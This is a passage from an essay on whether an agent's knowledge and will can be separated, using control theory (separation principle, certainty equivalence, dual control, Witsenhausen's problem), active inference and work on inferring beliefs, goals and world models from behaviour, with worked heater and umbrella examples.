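McCarthy and Hayes, by contrast, have to decide where an agent ends before they can say what it can do. If they are right, we can't use "I can" to find the border of the self, because its meaning depends on where the border is drawn. Someone whose arm is numb after sleeping on it can raise the arm if the border is drawn at the shoulder joint, but not if it is drawn at the nerves. Turchin's definition of necessity as whatever we cannot change at will has the same problem, because it relies on "cannot" without explaining it.

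McCarthy and Hayes think some ways of dividing up the world are better than others. They imagine two Martians watching a meeting. One sees several people, while the other treats all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and will go on doing so after the meeting ends. McCarthy and Hayes also argue by counting that very few automata split into two parts that exchange only a few different signals. When one does, it is very unlikely that a completely different division would work as well. This gives an objective reason to draw borders around people, but it doesn't show that a similar border separates will from knowledge inside a person. Joslyn and Turchin need that border, and McCarthy and Hayes only supposed that there might be an organ of will.

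Turchin's account of freedom doesn't depend on the two-part structure, since a decaying atom is just as unpredictable even though it stores no information and keeps no goal. MacKay's argument requires an agent with physically stored beliefs that can affect its choices, but the part that believes and the part that chooses need not be separate. The argument works best when they are closely connected, because an agent whose choice did not respond to its beliefs would be like the settled woman. McCarthy and Hayes's basic definition applies to anything with an output, including a thermostat. The two parts matter only when "can" must account for what an agent knows, as with the President's number, or when the agent uses its alternatives to decide. McCarthy later called the second case simple deterministic free will, in which one part of the mechanism works out the possible actions and their consequences,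 and another decides which is preferable and carries it out. He thought that almost no animal behaviour met this standard.

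## When informing and choosing can be separated

Control engineers have a practical reason to want a division like the one McCarthy's simple deterministic free will requires. If they can design an estimator without knowing what the controller will use it for, they can reuse it for other tasks, and two teams can work on the two parts independently. The finished machine performs worse than one designed as a whole for some problems but not others. The mathematical results that identify these problems matter for Turchin's argument because they show when an information device can work without reference to the goal.

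### The separation principle

Under certain conditions, the separation principle lets engineers design estimation and control separately without losing performance. In the standard case, the system is linear, so its next state is a weighted sum of its present state, the action and random noise, and each reading is a weighted sum of the state and more noise. The quantity to be minimized is quadratic, a sum of squared errors and squared actions. The noise is Gaussian (normally distributed) with known variances. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problem. The best controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter, then applies to that estimate the rule that would be best if the state were known exactly.

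Take the room whose temperature the Kalman filter estimated at 20.4 degrees with a variance of 0.8. Let x be its true temperature, 22 the target and u the number of degrees by which the heating raises the temperature. The cost is

(x + u − 22)² + u².

The controller doesn't know x, so it minimises the average cost. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, which gives

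average cost = (20.4 + u − 22)² + 0.8 + u² = (u − 1.6)² + u² + 0.8.

The best u is 0.8, with an average cost of 2.08. Uncertainty about the temperature adds 0.8 to the cost whatever the controller does. With a variance of 4, the cost would rise to 5.28, but the best u would still be 0.8. The decision maker therefore needs only one number from the information device.

This example has a stronger property than separation, called certainty equivalence, which means that the best action is the one that would be best if the estimate were exactly true. Derpich and Yüksel (2022), in *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited*, define it by comparing the noisy system with one that has no noise and whose state the controller can observe. Certainty equivalence holds if the best rule for the noiseless system is also best for the noisy one when applied to the average of the possible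 states. They also point out that in a linear system that moves in discrete steps, separation holds for non-Gaussian noise too, although the estimator is then no longer linear. The heating calculation shows why, since it uses the mean and variance of the temperature but not the shape of its distribution.

When a controller acts many times, its actions could also affect how uncertain it is later. In the LQG problem they don't, because the Kalman filter's variance depends on neither the readings nor the heating. This independence left the variance too low when the sensor broke, but here it lets the designer choose actions without considering whether they would change later uncertainty.

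Economists found certainty equivalence before engineers did. Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, credit Herbert Simon and Henri Theil with stating it first. Simon published his result in 1956. Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, considered a policy maker who plans over several periods and receives new information in each. Under his conditions, the best first action is the same as if every uncertain quantity were certain to equal its average. A planner can therefore work from average forecasts without calculating full probability distributions.

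Rudolf Kalman stated the engineering version explicitly in 1960, writing that one could first compute the best approximation of the state from past readings and then compute the action from that approximation. In 1968 W. M. Wonham proved a more general separation theorem for systems that change continuously.

### When uncertainty changes the choice

Now suppose that the controller doesn't know how strong the heater is. A setting of u raises the temperature by bu, where b has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. For example, the heater may be equally likely to be broken (b = 0) or twice as strong as expected (b = 2). If b is independent of the error in the temperature estimate,

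average cost = (u − 1.6)² + u² + u² + 0.8.

The additional u² appears because driving the heater harder magnifies the effect of its unpredictability. The best setting falls from 0.8 to about 0.53. Keeping it at 0.8 would give an average loss of 2.72 instead of 2.51. The economist William Brainard similarly argued in 1967 that a government unsure how strongly a policy works should often use less of it.

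Even the instruction to act as if the estimate were true can be ambiguous. An engineer who replaces b by its average of 1 gets a setting of 0.8. Another might record the square root of the heater's strength, which is 0 or about 1.41, with an average of about 0.71. Squaring this average gives an assumed strength of 0.5 and a setting of 0.64, although the heater is the same. Van de Water and Willems found this ambiguity in earlier definitions of certainty equivalence. They propose working out the best action for each possibility and averaging the actions. The best actions are 0 for the broken heater and 0.64 for the strong one, so their method gives 0.32 however the engineer records the strength. But the best setting when the strength is unknown is 0.53, so the heater problem isn't certainty equivalent by their definition either. They prove that the LQG problem is certainty equivalent by this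 definition.

A different cost can also make uncertainty matter. Suppose the heater works reliably again, but the room contains seedlings, and the cost rises by 10 if the room gets warmer than 23 degrees. If the temperature were known to be 20.4, the best u would still be 0.8. If the temperature is normally distributed around 20.4, the best u is about 0.69 with a variance of 0.8 and about 0.51 with a variance of 4. The decision maker needs the probability that the room will overheat, which the estimate alone doesn't determine. The information device can still calculate the probabilities without any information about the seedlings.

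Malinvaud (1969), in *First Order Certainty Equivalence*, showed that an approximate form of the property holds much more widely, if the functions involved are smooth enough to differentiate. For example, if the standard deviation of the heater's strength is 0.1 instead of 1, the best setting is about 0.796, almost the same as under certainty. Treating an estimate as exact can therefore be a good shortcut when the uncertainty is small, but it is riskier when a small error could do great harm, as with the seedlings.

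### Acting to find out

Running the heater can also reveal whether it works. Around 1960, the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum coined the term "dual control" for using actions both to steer a system and to learn about it.

Suppose the room is exactly at its target, but a cold front will soon make it 4 degrees too cold. The heater is again equally likely to be broken or twice as strong as expected. A controller that assumes an average heater leaves it off for now and sets it to 2 when the front arrives, for an average penalty of 12. A more cautious controller accounts for the uncertainty and sets it to about 1.33, which reduces the average penalty to 10.67.

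A third controller tests the heater before the front arrives, using a setting of 0.5. If the heater is broken, nothing happens; if it works, the room becomes one degree too warm. If the thermometer can detect this warming and the extra heat escapes before the front arrives, the test adds 0.75 to the average cost. The controller then leaves a broken heater off or chooses 1.6 for a working one, at an average cost of 9.6. The total is 10.35, so the test lowers the overall cost even though it heats a room that is already warm enough.

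Whether the information is worth collecting depends on the goal and on future conditions. If the front would make the room only 1 degree too cold, the test would add a penalty of 0.75 and reduce later penalties by less than 0.07. With a less accurate thermometer, the controller would need a stronger pulse to get any information, which would disturb the room more.

Control theorists say a system has no dual effect when actions don't affect the spread of later estimation errors. In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse published an influential theorem stating that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, certainty equivalence holds exactly when there is no dual effect. Derpich and Yüksel found an error in half of the proof. In their counterexample, the state is equally likely to be positive or negative, and the first reading gives no information about it. The second reading shows only the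 state's sign. Pushing the state in one direction before the second reading would make the sign easier to guess in advance, so the reading would be less informative. But the first reading gives no reason to push in either direction, so the certainty-equivalent action is not to push, which is also the best action for learning. Certainty equivalence therefore holds even though actions can affect information.

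In dual control, the decision maker partly determines what information the device collects. People do this when they run an experiment or shake a present to guess its contents. Turchin's description of a device that collects information for a decision maker to use still fits, but only if the decision maker can also direct the device to collect more.

### What an agent must remember

A weaker separation still holds in dual control. If an agent remembers all its readings and actions, and has probabilities for how the world works, it can calculate its belief state without knowing its goal. It first predicts how its latest action changed each possible state. It then multiplies the probability of each state by the probability of the new reading in that state, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

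Suppose the thermometer shows a rise of one degree after the heater is tested, but its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one degree. This reading is about 1.65 times as likely if the heater works as if it is broken, so the probability that it works rises from 50 to about 62 per cent. Someone growing orchids and someone trying to save fuel should get the same answer from the same test, because the calculation uses the heater setting and the reading but not anyone's goal.

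The belief state also contains all the information from the past that matters for the next choice. Future readings and costs depend only on the present state and what happens from now on, so the same action is best after any two histories that lead to the same belief state. Engineers therefore call the belief state a sufficient statistic. The best agent can consist of one procedure that updates beliefs and another that uses them to choose actions. The second procedure can still account for the benefit of testing the heater, because it can calculate how the test would change later beliefs.

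This is probably the best mathematical support for Turchin's division, but it requires a lot from the information device, which may have to give the decision maker a probability for every possible state rather than one estimated temperature. Derpich and Yüksel note that working with such distributions is computationally hard in general.

Informing and choosing are also harder to separate when the decision maker doubts the model. Hansen and Sargent, in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, consider a decision maker who wants a rule that will work reasonably well even if the model is wrong. The problem still divides into a forecasting step and an optimising step, and only the forecasts change. But if guarding against a wrong model means shifting the forecasts towards the most harmful outcomes, the forecasts depend on what the decision maker cares about. Someone worried about frozen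 pipes would shift the forecast towards a cold night, and someone cooling a room full of computers would shift it towards a warm one.

Limited memory also makes the design of the information device depend on the goal again. Suppose a device can store only one yes-or-no answer about the temperature in a greenhouse. It should record whether the temperature is below 2 degrees if frost is the danger, or whether it is above 35 if the plants can't stand heat. An ideal device would pass on a full belief state in both cases, but this one has to discard information, and the goal determines what it can discard.

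Hans Witsenhausen published a more surprising example in 1968. *Review of the Witsenhausen Problem* (Yu-Chi Ho, 2008) describes it as the simplest possible LQG problem with perfect memory removed. A random number x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The first decision maker sees x exactly and can move it by any amount u₁, for a penalty of 0.04u₁². The second sees the moved number with noise of standard deviation 1, estimates it, and subtracts the estimate from the actual moved number without penalty. The square of what remains is added to the total penalty. The two decision makers could be the same agent at different times, if the agent forgets what it saw and did the first time.

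| Strategy | Average first cost | Average second cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second decision maker remembers everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best linear rules, without memory | 0.002 | 0.958 | 0.96 |
| Move x to 5 or −5, without memory | 0.404 | Almost 0 | 0.404 |

With perfect memory, the first decision maker can leave x alone and the second can subtract x exactly. Without perfect memory, the best linear rules move x only about 4 per cent of the way towards zero and leave the second decision maker to estimate the result. Witsenhausen found a better rule, in which the first decision maker moves every positive number to 5 and every negative number to −5. This incurs a large penalty, but the move now also acts as a signal. The second decision maker has to distinguish only two widely separated numbers, so the noise almost never causes a mistake.

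The second decision maker has to know the first one's rule to interpret the signal. A signal of 4.3 implies that the number is about 4.1 under the linear rules but almost certainly 5 under Witsenhausen's. An agent that remembered the original number and its own action could work out the new number without knowing the rule. Without that memory, the best way to estimate and the best way to choose depend on each other, so designing one first and then the other no longer guarantees the best result.

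People use actions in this way when they lean a parcel against the front door to remind themselves to post it. The parcel is in the way all evening, but its position stores the reminder until morning, so they don't have to keep it in their heads.

Witsenhausen's problem proved very difficult. Ho reports a numerical solution from 2001, more than thirty years after Witsenhausen posed it, but no formula for the best rule. Limited memory doesn't always make a problem this hard. Bansal and Basar (1987), in *Stochastic Teams with Nonclassical Information Revisited*, studied a family of similar problems and traced the difficulty to a term in the cost function that multiplies the two decisions together. Without such a term, linear rules remain best.

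### The classical sandwich

The philosopher Susan Hurley criticised a common picture of the mind that she called the "classical sandwich", in which perception and action are the slices of bread and cognition is the filling. This picture resembles the sense-think-act cycle that Brooks rejected in robotics.

Baltieri and Buckley (2018), in *The modularity of action and perception revisited using control theory and active inference*, argue that the separation principle makes this picture precise, with the estimator corresponding to perception and the controller to action. They connect this with Jerry Fodor's theory that perceptual and motor systems are modules, each with limited access to information elsewhere in the mind. They also argue that constant feedback between an agent and its surroundings isn't enough to make perception and action inseparable, contrary to what critics of the sandwich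 often say. An LQG system reacts continuously to its surroundings, yet engineers can still design its estimator and controller separately.

Baltieri and Buckley list five conditions for separation: linear dynamics and observations, Gaussian noise, known variances, a quadratic cost, and an estimator that has access to everything affecting the system, including the controller's actions. Animals and their surroundings are highly nonlinear, and it is unclear whether nervous systems keep track of variances. Baltieri and Buckley accept that a system might approximately meet the first four conditions, so they base most of their argument on the last.

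The Kalman filter shows why this condition matters. If its second update had left out the heater's effect, its estimate would have been 21.7 degrees instead of 22.7. Neuroscientists have long proposed that the brain similarly sends its sensory systems a copy of its motor commands, known as an efference copy. This would help explain why the world seems to stay still when people move their eyes but to jump when they press gently on the side of an open eye.

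Information flows from motor to sensory areas of the brain, but Baltieri and Buckley cite researchers who dispute whether it is an accurate copy of the command. They argue that such a copy is either present or absent, "with no room for approximation". That seems too strong. A sensory system could receive a delayed or inaccurate copy and treat the error as extra noise, as a filter allows for draughts. Its estimates would be worse than with an accurate copy but better than with none.

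Their claim that the conditions are necessary is also too strong, given Derpich and Yüksel's point about non-Gaussian noise and the fact that an agent with a good memory can separate belief from choice in a nonlinear world too. But their argument does show that the two parts have to communicate in both directions, since the estimator needs information about the controller's actions, though not about the reasons for them.

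The sandwich model also divides the mind differently than Turchin does. Thinking and planning happen in the filling, and Fodor thought they were not modular. What people know and what they want both belong there, so Turchin's line between knowledge and will runs through the filling. Evidence that perception and action are tightly connected therefore doesn't by itself show that beliefs and desires are tightly connected.

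### Goals as expectations

Baltieri and Buckley's alternative is active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others. In this theory, an agent has a model that predicts its sensations, and its goals are among these predictions rather than in a separate cost function for actions. Perception and action both reduce the same quantity, called variational free energy, which in simple cases is a weighted sum of squared prediction errors. Perception reduces the errors by changing the agent's estimates, and action reduces them by changing what the agent senses.

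A much simplified room controller shows how this can work. Let y be the thermometer reading and m the controller's estimate of the temperature. The controller expects the room to be at 22 degrees, and it reduces

F = (y − m)² + (m − 22)².

If the thermometer reads 18, the estimate with the lowest F is 20, halfway between the reading and the expectation. The reading is lower than the estimate, so the controller heats the room. When the reading reaches 20, the estimate rises to 21 and the heating continues. The heating stops only when the reading and the estimate are both 22. The controller reaches its goal because, until then, it overestimates the room's temperature.

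Without the second term, the estimate m would equal the reading. It would be as accurate as the thermometer, but the heating would have no error to reduce. If the second term counted much more than the first, the estimate would stay near 22 even in a freezing room. Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*, conclude that in architectures like this, inaccurate perception is a precondition for acting.

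A simulation tested the idea with a one-kilogram block on a frictionless surface. The block started at a random position and speed, and the controller had to bring it to rest at a fixed point. An LQG controller tracked five blocks accurately and brought them to the target. The active inference controller expected the block to behave as if an imaginary spring pulled it to the target and an imaginary damper slowed it down. Its estimates were very inaccurate, but its blocks also reached the target.

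Baltieri and Buckley then applied an outside force that neither controller's model included. The blocks under LQG control drifted away from the target, and the controller's estimates of their movement became wrong. The active inference controller held its blocks in place.

This result shows a weakness in an LQG controller with an incomplete model, but it doesn't show that separating estimation from control was the cause, because only the active inference controller had a remedy for steady forces. Baltieri and Buckley explain that active inference succeeds here because it is equivalent to integral control, the method a house controller can use to cancel a steady loss of heat. Engineers can also add an integrator to an LQG controller, or include the unknown force in its model as another slowly changing quantity for the filter to estimate. With the second method, the estimator still doesn't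 need information about the target.

Active inference raises a more direct question for Turchin, because its goals have the form of expectations. If people work this way, they might seem to have no desires, only beliefs about what will happen. Critics object that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprises could stay in a dark, silent room, where very little would surprise it. Friston and his colleagues reply that people don't expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, so staying in one would violate their expectations. The philosopher Colin Klein argued in *What Do Predictive Coders Want?* (2018) that purely predictive theories still have serious trouble explaining motivation.

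The reply about dark rooms works only if some expectations resist evidence. A person who has been locked in a cellar for a week has good grounds to expect another day there, but still wants to get out. Ordinary beliefs change when the evidence goes against them, but the block controller keeps believing in a spring that never pulls on the block, and it acts because this belief doesn't change. An expectation that an agent keeps against the evidence and makes true by acting is most of what people ordinarily mean by a desire. Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer defended a similar view in *Active Inference Models Do Not Contradict Folk Psychology* (2022), arguing that the preferences in the theory's models of decision making can stand for desires even though the mathematics treats them as beliefs. Baltieri and Buckley themselves write of an agent's "desires".

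By the test applied to the early machines, the simplified controller has a separate goal, because an engineer can change its target from 22 to 26 without touching the thermometer or the heater. But with a reading of 18, that change also raises the controller's estimate from 20 to 22, whereas a Kalman filter's estimate stays the same when someone changes the target. In active inference of this kind, one can still identify the agent's goal, but the goal affects the agent's estimate of the world. This makes it a harder case for Turchin's claim about knowledge than for his claim about will.

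### Günther on cognition and volition

In Baltieri's doctoral thesis, *Active inference* (2019), action and perception minimise a single function by adjusting different variables. Gotthard Günther had reached a similar view through philosophy, calling reason and will one activity seen from two viewpoints. A short version of his essay on cognition and volition appeared in 1971 and the full text in 1979. According to Vogd and Harth, in *Das Bewusstsein der Maschinen* (2023), Günther wrote his doctorate on Hegel's logic and worked at Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois from 1961 to 1972.

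Günther illustrates the two viewpoints with two mirror-image diagrams. In both, a small square represents the subject and the larger rectangle around it represents the environment. For cognition, an arrow runs from the environment into the subject, because the world determines what is true. The alternatives are inside the subject, which can affirm or deny a claim. For volition, the arrow runs outwards, and the subject determines which of the alternatives in the environment becomes real.

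Günther's example is Buridan's ass, standing midway between two equally attractive bales of hay. If its surroundings completely determined its behaviour, it would starve, because nothing in them favours either bale. As a matter of knowledge, both bales are equally real, but when the ass turns to one, the other remains only something it might have eaten. Günther still considers an act of will as fully caused as an avalanche, but he thinks the causes pass through the subject's image of the world and gain structure on the way.

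In *Gotthard Guenther's Claim for a Cybernetics of Volition*, Karl-Heinz Simon (2016) interprets cognition and volition as two halves of a feedback loop that runs from the environment through cognition to the subject and back through volition. On this reading, Günther's thesis is compatible with the separation principle, since an LQG controller also has an inward and an outward half, which engineers can design separately.

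The stronger claim, that informing and choosing are the same activity, is easier to test. If it is true of a system, changing the system's goal should also change how it processes information. This happens in the simplified active inference controller but not in an LQG controller. Psychologists have looked for similar effects in people. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning reported in 2006 that people shown a figure that could be read as a letter or a number tended to see whichever would get them orange juice instead of an unpleasant drink. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that experiments of this kind often fail to distinguish what people see from what they judge or report. Even a clear effect would show only that wanting influences seeing, which could also happen if the two were separate parts and one sent a signal to the other.

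Günther could answer that the LQG controller is irrelevant because it isn't a subject. He thought that the computers of his time could not distinguish their own processes from what those processes refer to. He also proposed that a living system's organisation forces it to act when its surroundings don't determine what it should do. But a travel program and Walter's tortoise both pass this test, which Günther set for the ass. The program can take the first of two equally good options on its list, and the tortoise set off towards whichever of two equal lights its photocell found first.

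Günther's explanation of when a subject thinks and when it wills is harder to check. He says the environment dominates when its structure is more complex than the subject's, and the subject takes over when the environment is less complex from the subject's standpoint. He gives no way to measure the two complexities before the subject acts, so the theory can't predict which will happen. He hoped to make the connection exact with a new logical operator that exchanges form and content. To test it, someone would have to derive from it a situation in which a subject would behave differently from an ordinary estimator joined to a controller.

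## Telling the two parts apart in a finished agent

Engineers who join an estimator to a controller can tell them apart because they built both. We have no design that shows the two parts in a person, or in a neural network that has learned its task from examples, since nobody decides where in the network its information or goals will go. Turchin still applied his division to people. Checking it requires finding the two parts in an existing agent, either by watching what it does or by looking inside.

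### Trading probabilities against values

Ann and Ben decide each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Ann thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, and she minds getting wet four times as much as carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Ben minds both equally, but he thinks the chance of rain is 80 per cent.

| | Chance of rain | Loss from getting wet | Loss from carrying it for nothing | Average loss without umbrella | Average loss with umbrella |
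|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 |

Both take the umbrella. Their choices depend only on the products in the last two columns, which are the same, so an observer who sees only the choices can't tell Ann's beliefs and values from Ben's. One can construct any number of such pairs by multiplying the probability of each kind of weather by any positive number, dividing every loss in that weather by the same number, and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Using 1.6 for rain and 0.4 for dry weather turns Ann's figures into Ben's.

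Watching them learn doesn't help. Suppose a barometer gives a reading that is eight times as likely before a dry day as before a wet one. Ann's odds of rain fall from 1:1 to 1:8, and weighting them by her losses gives 4:8. Ben's odds fall from 4:1 to 4:8, and his losses are equal, so his weighted odds are also 4:8 and both leave the umbrella at home.

A bet looks more promising, but it assumes that £10 is worth the same to Ben in any weather. If it is, and each of them can choose to win £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry, Ann should have no preference and Ben should choose rain. But if Ben likes to spend his money at an outdoor café, and £10 is worth four times as much to him on a dry day, he has no preference either.

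Decision theorists call values of this sort state-dependent utilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single set of probabilities. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize is worth the same whatever else happens. Robert Aumann objected to this assumption in a 1971 letter to Savage, describing a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. The man would rather bet on her survival than on a coin, even if he thinks the chances are equal, because the money would mean little to him without her.

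An observer could ask Ann how likely she thinks rain is. This works well with honest people, but it relies on her words having their usual meaning, and it doesn't work on a thermostat. The observer could also settle the matter by assuming that her probabilities match the weather records, but that assumes her information device works well.

### Controllers that minimise a cost nobody wrote

A goal is no easier to infer from behaviour. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) started with a control rule and looked for every cost function that would make it the best, reversing the usual problem of finding the best rule for a given cost function.

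For a one-step version, let e be the error in a room's temperature and u the correction the heating or cooling makes. A controller that minimises

(e + u)² + r·u²

should choose u = −e/(1 + r). With r = 1 it removes half the error, and with r = 2 it removes a third. An electrician who wires up a circuit that always removes a third of the error, without a thought about costs, has therefore built the ideal controller for someone who gives the squared correction twice the weight of the squared error. Even a circuit that overshoots, with a correction one and a half times the error, is ideal for r = −1/3, which would suit someone who likes large corrections for their own sake.

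One rule can also suit several goals. The rule "remove half the error" minimises the formula above with r = 1, but it also minimises (u + e/2)², which penalises only departures from the rule. The first formula describes someone who cares about temperature and fuel, and the second describes someone who cares only about following a procedure. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, worked out the conditions under which two criteria lead to the same rule.

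Kalman's result rules out some controllers because he limited the permitted cost functions. He considered linear systems with one control variable, fixed linear rules, states that the controller can measure, and quadratic costs with constant weights. The best known of his tests for controllers requires that feedback never increase the system's sensitivity to disturbances at any frequency.

Kreindler and Jameson (1972) then showed how much depends on the limits placed on the objective function. If it may include the product of the state and the action, every linear system whose feedback responds only to the present state is optimal for some objective function. For example, a faulty controller that heats a room in proportion to how far it is already too hot, so that u = e/2, perfectly minimises (u − e/2)², which includes a product of e and u when expanded. With a still more general objective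 function, they extended the result to smooth linear controllers that have memory.

Near its running speed, Watt's governor behaves roughly like a linear controller, so an engineer could probably find a cost function that it minimises. But the spindle, arms and valve don't contain that function. Turchin's decision maker is supposed to store its goals, and a device's good performance by some standard isn't evidence that any part of it stores that standard.

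### Planners and rewards

People often fail to do what would best serve their goals, which makes the inference even harder. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) supposed that an observer already knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer wants to split the policy into a reward function, which scores states and actions, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion.

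They proved in one line that any reward function fits any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce that policy anyway. Suppose a father usually beats his daughter at chess. The obvious explanation is that he wants to win and plays fairly well, but these explanations predict exactly the same moves:

| Planner | Reward function | The father, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Makes these moves whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
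| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move he would make, 0 for others | Wants to make precisely the moves he makes |
| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move he would make, 0 for others | Always does what he likes least |
| Reverses his ordinary planner | Reverses his ordinary reward | Wants to lose, and is hopeless at it |

A scientist would normally reject the odd explanations because they are more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measured complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to generate the father's policy, and those in the first three rows need only a few more lines of code than the policy itself, so hardly any explanation could be simpler. The explanation in the last row is the ordinary one with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple, but a helper who believed it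 would try to make the father lose.

They also argued, without proving it, that the correct explanation is more complicated than the first three because it has to specify each of a person's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest.

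Stronger assumptions can restore a unique answer, or at least narrow the range. Economists who infer preferences from purchases usually assume that buyers choose what they prefer. Many computer scientists assume instead that people are noisily rational, meaning that they are more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. In a common version, someone choosing between two options picks the one worth one unit more about 73 per cent of the time. This assumption allows for occasional mistakes but not regular ones. A person whose steep discounting makes them always take the smaller, earlier reward would seem to prefer it, even if they planned to wait and regret not waiting.

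Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and they compare their result with David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is. The comparison is a little misleading, because the question is whether the father wants to win, not whether he ought to. Their proof shows that his moves don't settle this question, but something else about him might. Even with the right reward function, an observer would have only half of Turchin's division, because the planner mixes what the father knows about chess with how he chooses.

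### Recovering a world model from choices

An observer who sets the agent's goals can learn much more. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that the choices of a sufficiently capable agent reveal the probabilities that govern its surroundings. Their agent is a rule that picks an action given a goal and the history so far. They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other and the agent always sees which state it is in. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent is sufficiently capable if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

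Suppose a robot faces a sticking door that opens with probability p at each push, and that it can always return and try again. The tester gives it a goal with two alternatives. It can press a red button and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or press a green button and then open it more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one alternative. If p is 0.7, an ideal robot presses green when k is 6, because the chance of more than six successes is 65 per cent. It presses red when k is 7, because the chance of at most seven is 62 per cent. The tester can infer from this switch that p is about 0.7 without seeing the door.

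Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For a door with p = 0.7 and goals up to 101 steps long, the error is at most about 0.065 for an ideal agent and 0.092 for one guaranteed at least half the best possible success rate. Longer goals make the estimate more accurate. For rare events, the error can be large relative to p. If p is 0.001, the bound for the ideal agent is more than four times p, so an agent can be very capable and still know little about unlikely events.

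The agent also has to plan more than one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that if an ideal agent's goals all concern the next moment, its policy doesn't usefully narrow down any of these probabilities. Its choices may show that one action is more likely to work than another, but not how likely either is.

In one experiment, agents were trained on records of random movement through a made-up world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

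Unlike the good regulator theorem, this result produces a model that predicts what will happen next. It is good evidence that an agent with many possible tasks needs what Turchin's information device supplies, but it doesn't identify the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems. Planning finds a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a world model, and their own method finds the world model from a policy and a goal. None of these methods finds both the world model and the goal from the policy alone. Their requirement that the agent be good at its tasks serves the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions, since it excludes a robot that tries to do the opposite of what it is told.

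The recovered probabilities need not be ones the agent uses, either. If Ben had to choose between a prize for rain and an equal prize for dry weather, and his values exactly offset his belief, the tester would conclude that he thought the chances were even. Richens and colleagues say they aim to recover the real probabilities, not the agent's subjective ones, although a variant that assumes the agent acts almost ideally by its own model would recover the subjective ones. The theorem also does not imply that the model is a separate part. A table with an action for every history and goal would meet the conditions, but one could not change its model without rewriting the actions.

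Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random and can't see everything, as long as δ is below one half. He also found a simpler test for agents that don't randomise. Asked either to open the sticking door several times running or to fail once, an ideal robot would choose three successes (34 per cent likely) over one failure (30 per cent), but one failure over four successes (24 per cent). These two choices show that p is between 0.68 and 0.72.

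Cifuentes points out a strange consequence of the extension. A robot that sees nothing could meet the conditions, because it has unlimited time and can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It needs the right probability only for its first choice, and it may reach the goal without ever finding out. If the goals concerned what the robot observes instead of what happens, it would not have to know the underlying world. A penalty for delay might also make the theorem false. The result therefore depends partly on goals that an actual animal would rarely have.

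### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Psychologists can give a person a new task and see whether the same beliefs explain their behaviour. Neil Houlsby and colleagues did this in *Cognitive Tomography Reveals Complex, Task-Independent Mental Representations* (2013). In one task, people judged which of two faces looked more familiar, and in the other they picked the odd one out of three. The researchers inferred from each person's answers how likely that person thought different faces were. These expectations varied greatly between people, but each person's were much the same in both tasks. Expectations inferred from one task also predicted the same person's answers in the other.

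Caplette and Turk-Browne (2024), in *Computational reconstruction of mental representations using human behavior*, used a similar approach with a wider range of concepts. They asked people what they saw in images made of random visual features from a neural network, and inferred which features each person associated with each concept. The results predicted how people responded to new images and in a new task.

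Both studies support something like an information store that persists when the goal changes, which would count as separate by the test applied to the early machines. But the researchers had to make assumptions about how people turn expectations into answers, including, in effect, that a correct answer is worth the same for every face. The studies also examined perception more than the beliefs and desires that people argue about, so they don't show that someone's view of a political party is equally independent of what they want.

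### Which way a state has to fit

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* also describes a case in which looking inside an agent could settle what its behaviour leaves open. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds three kings and two tens, a hand that loses only if Bob has the other two tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. Like Ann and Ben, the two Alices differ in both belief and value but do the same thing.

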